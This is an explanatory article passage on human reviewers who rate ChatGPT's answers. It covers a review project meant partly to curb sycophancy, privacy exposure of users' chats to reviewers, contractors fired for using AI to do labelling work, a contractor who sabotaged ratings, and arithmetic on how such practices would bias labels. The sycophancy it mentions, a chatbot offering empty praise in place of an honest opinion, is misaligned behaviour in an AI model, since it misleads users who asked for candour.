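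A Project Lily reviewer first reads a real ChatGPT prompt, which can include a whole conversation. The reviewer then summarizes what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques several of ChatGPT's answers. One guide asks for answers that are accurate and helpful, in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The documents also show reviewers training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human-like. The 2022 labelers also had to work out what a user wanted before they rated and ranked answers, but Project Lily reviewers write this down as a separate step.

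Writing the summary first may help against sycophancy, because a reviewer who has noted that a user wants an honest opinion of a poem can mark down empty praise for not providing one. The reviewer is also not the person being flattered. But reviewers still have to recognize when a user is wrong, and the crowdworkers in the 2023 misconception test found that difficult without access to outside information.

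The work also exposes private conversations to strangers. People use ChatGPT as a therapist or friend, and in some of the prompts that 404 Media saw, users asked the chatbot to keep what they wrote secret. Reviewers do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a "user memories summary", which describes what the person has used ChatGPT for and may include where they live. The person who works with the prompts did not think users knew that people read their chats.

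OpenAI replied that it first runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. It acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through, and it warns in its description of the filter that the model can miss unusual identifiers. Under the guide, reviewers are supposed to escalate any prompt that contains personal information, but they can only do so after someone has read it. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

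### Labelers who use AI

Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had been fired for using AI to do their work. Such projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to one internal document. One contractor said that people used AI "all the time" and that it was the surest way to be fired. Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

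Some contractors check the work of others. Under their instructions, they may not use AI-detection software, which is described there as unreliable. They also may not tell a colleague why they suspect AI, because that would make AI use easier to hide. They look for an overall pattern, which may include repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work. These signs are easier to find in a written critique than in a choice between two answers.

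Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that supplies workers for AI training. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, described sabotaging the ratings by choosing answers at random or picking the worst. The contractor doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of others were rating too. The report does not say whether any of this work was for OpenAI.

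All of this comes from a few anonymous workers and leaked documents. Nobody has measured how common these practices are or how they affect the models.

Simple arithmetic suggests that a lone saboteur would have little effect. Suppose honest reviewers prefer one answer to another 73% of the time. If 1% of reviewers always chose the opposite of what an honest reviewer would, the figure would fall only to about 72.5%. Undisclosed AI use could do more damage, because reviewers who consult similar chatbots may share the same biases, and collecting more labels would not average those out. It could also make reviewers agree more often, so a company that used agreement to check quality might wrongly conclude that its labels had improved.
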